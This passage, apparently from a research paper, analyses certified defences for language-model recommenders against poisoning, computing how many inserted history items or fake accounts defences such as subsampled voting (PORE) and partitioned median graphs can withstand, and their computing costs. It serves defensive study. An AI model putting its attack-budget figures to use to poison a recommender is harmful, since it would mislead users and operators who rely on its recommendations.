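Suppose a history has 20 genuine items and three insertions. A random selection of ten items avoids all three insertions with probability

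(13 × 12 × 11) / (23 × 22 × 21) = 0.16

Most of the votes would then come from selections that contain an insertion. Clean selections make up 55% of the total if the operator keeps four items and 46% if the operator keeps five, so they have a majority only at four or fewer. For other attack budgets, the next table gives the largest selection that still leaves a clean majority.

| Insertions into a history of 20 items | Most items the operator can keep |
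|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |

Even if most votes are clean, the right item may not win, because the clean votes may be split among different items. But an item can stay in a top-five list without a majority. To push it out, the attacker has to give five other items at least as many votes.

Let q be the share of selections that are clean and p the share of clean selections that recommend the item. If the five competing items get no clean votes, the item is safe when

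qp > (1 − q) / 5

p must be more than about 17% if four items are kept and more than 100% if ten are kept, so no guarantee is possible with ten. Competing items would normally get some clean votes too, which raises the required p. *PORE* also considers several competing items together, which gives it stronger guarantees than treating them one at a time.

The drawbacks are that recommendations are based on four items instead of 20 and require a lot of computing. There are 8,855 ways to choose four items from 23. Running them all one after another, at roughly the 0.3 seconds P5 takes on LastFM, would take about 44 minutes per recommendation. A random sample of 1,000 would take five minutes and provide a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of certainty. RETURN's own vote among ten nearly identical runs provides no such guarantee.

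The reference database would need separate protection. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, propose a provably robust way to combine retrieved material when some of it may be corrupt. RETURN merges all histories into the same counts, so it has no separate sources to combine. An operator could create separate sources by dividing the accounts into 21 groups and building co-occurrence graphs for each group, then use the median of an item's 21 scores. Ten fake accounts could corrupt at most ten groups, so the median would stay within the range of the scores from clean groups.

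Building the separate graphs would take little computation, since it only involves counting, but each group would have far less data. The average MovieLens-1M film would have about 28 companions at distance 1 in each group, and the average Taobao product about one. The separate graphs would also not repair a recommender trained on the same fake accounts, or stop an inserted item that really fits the history.
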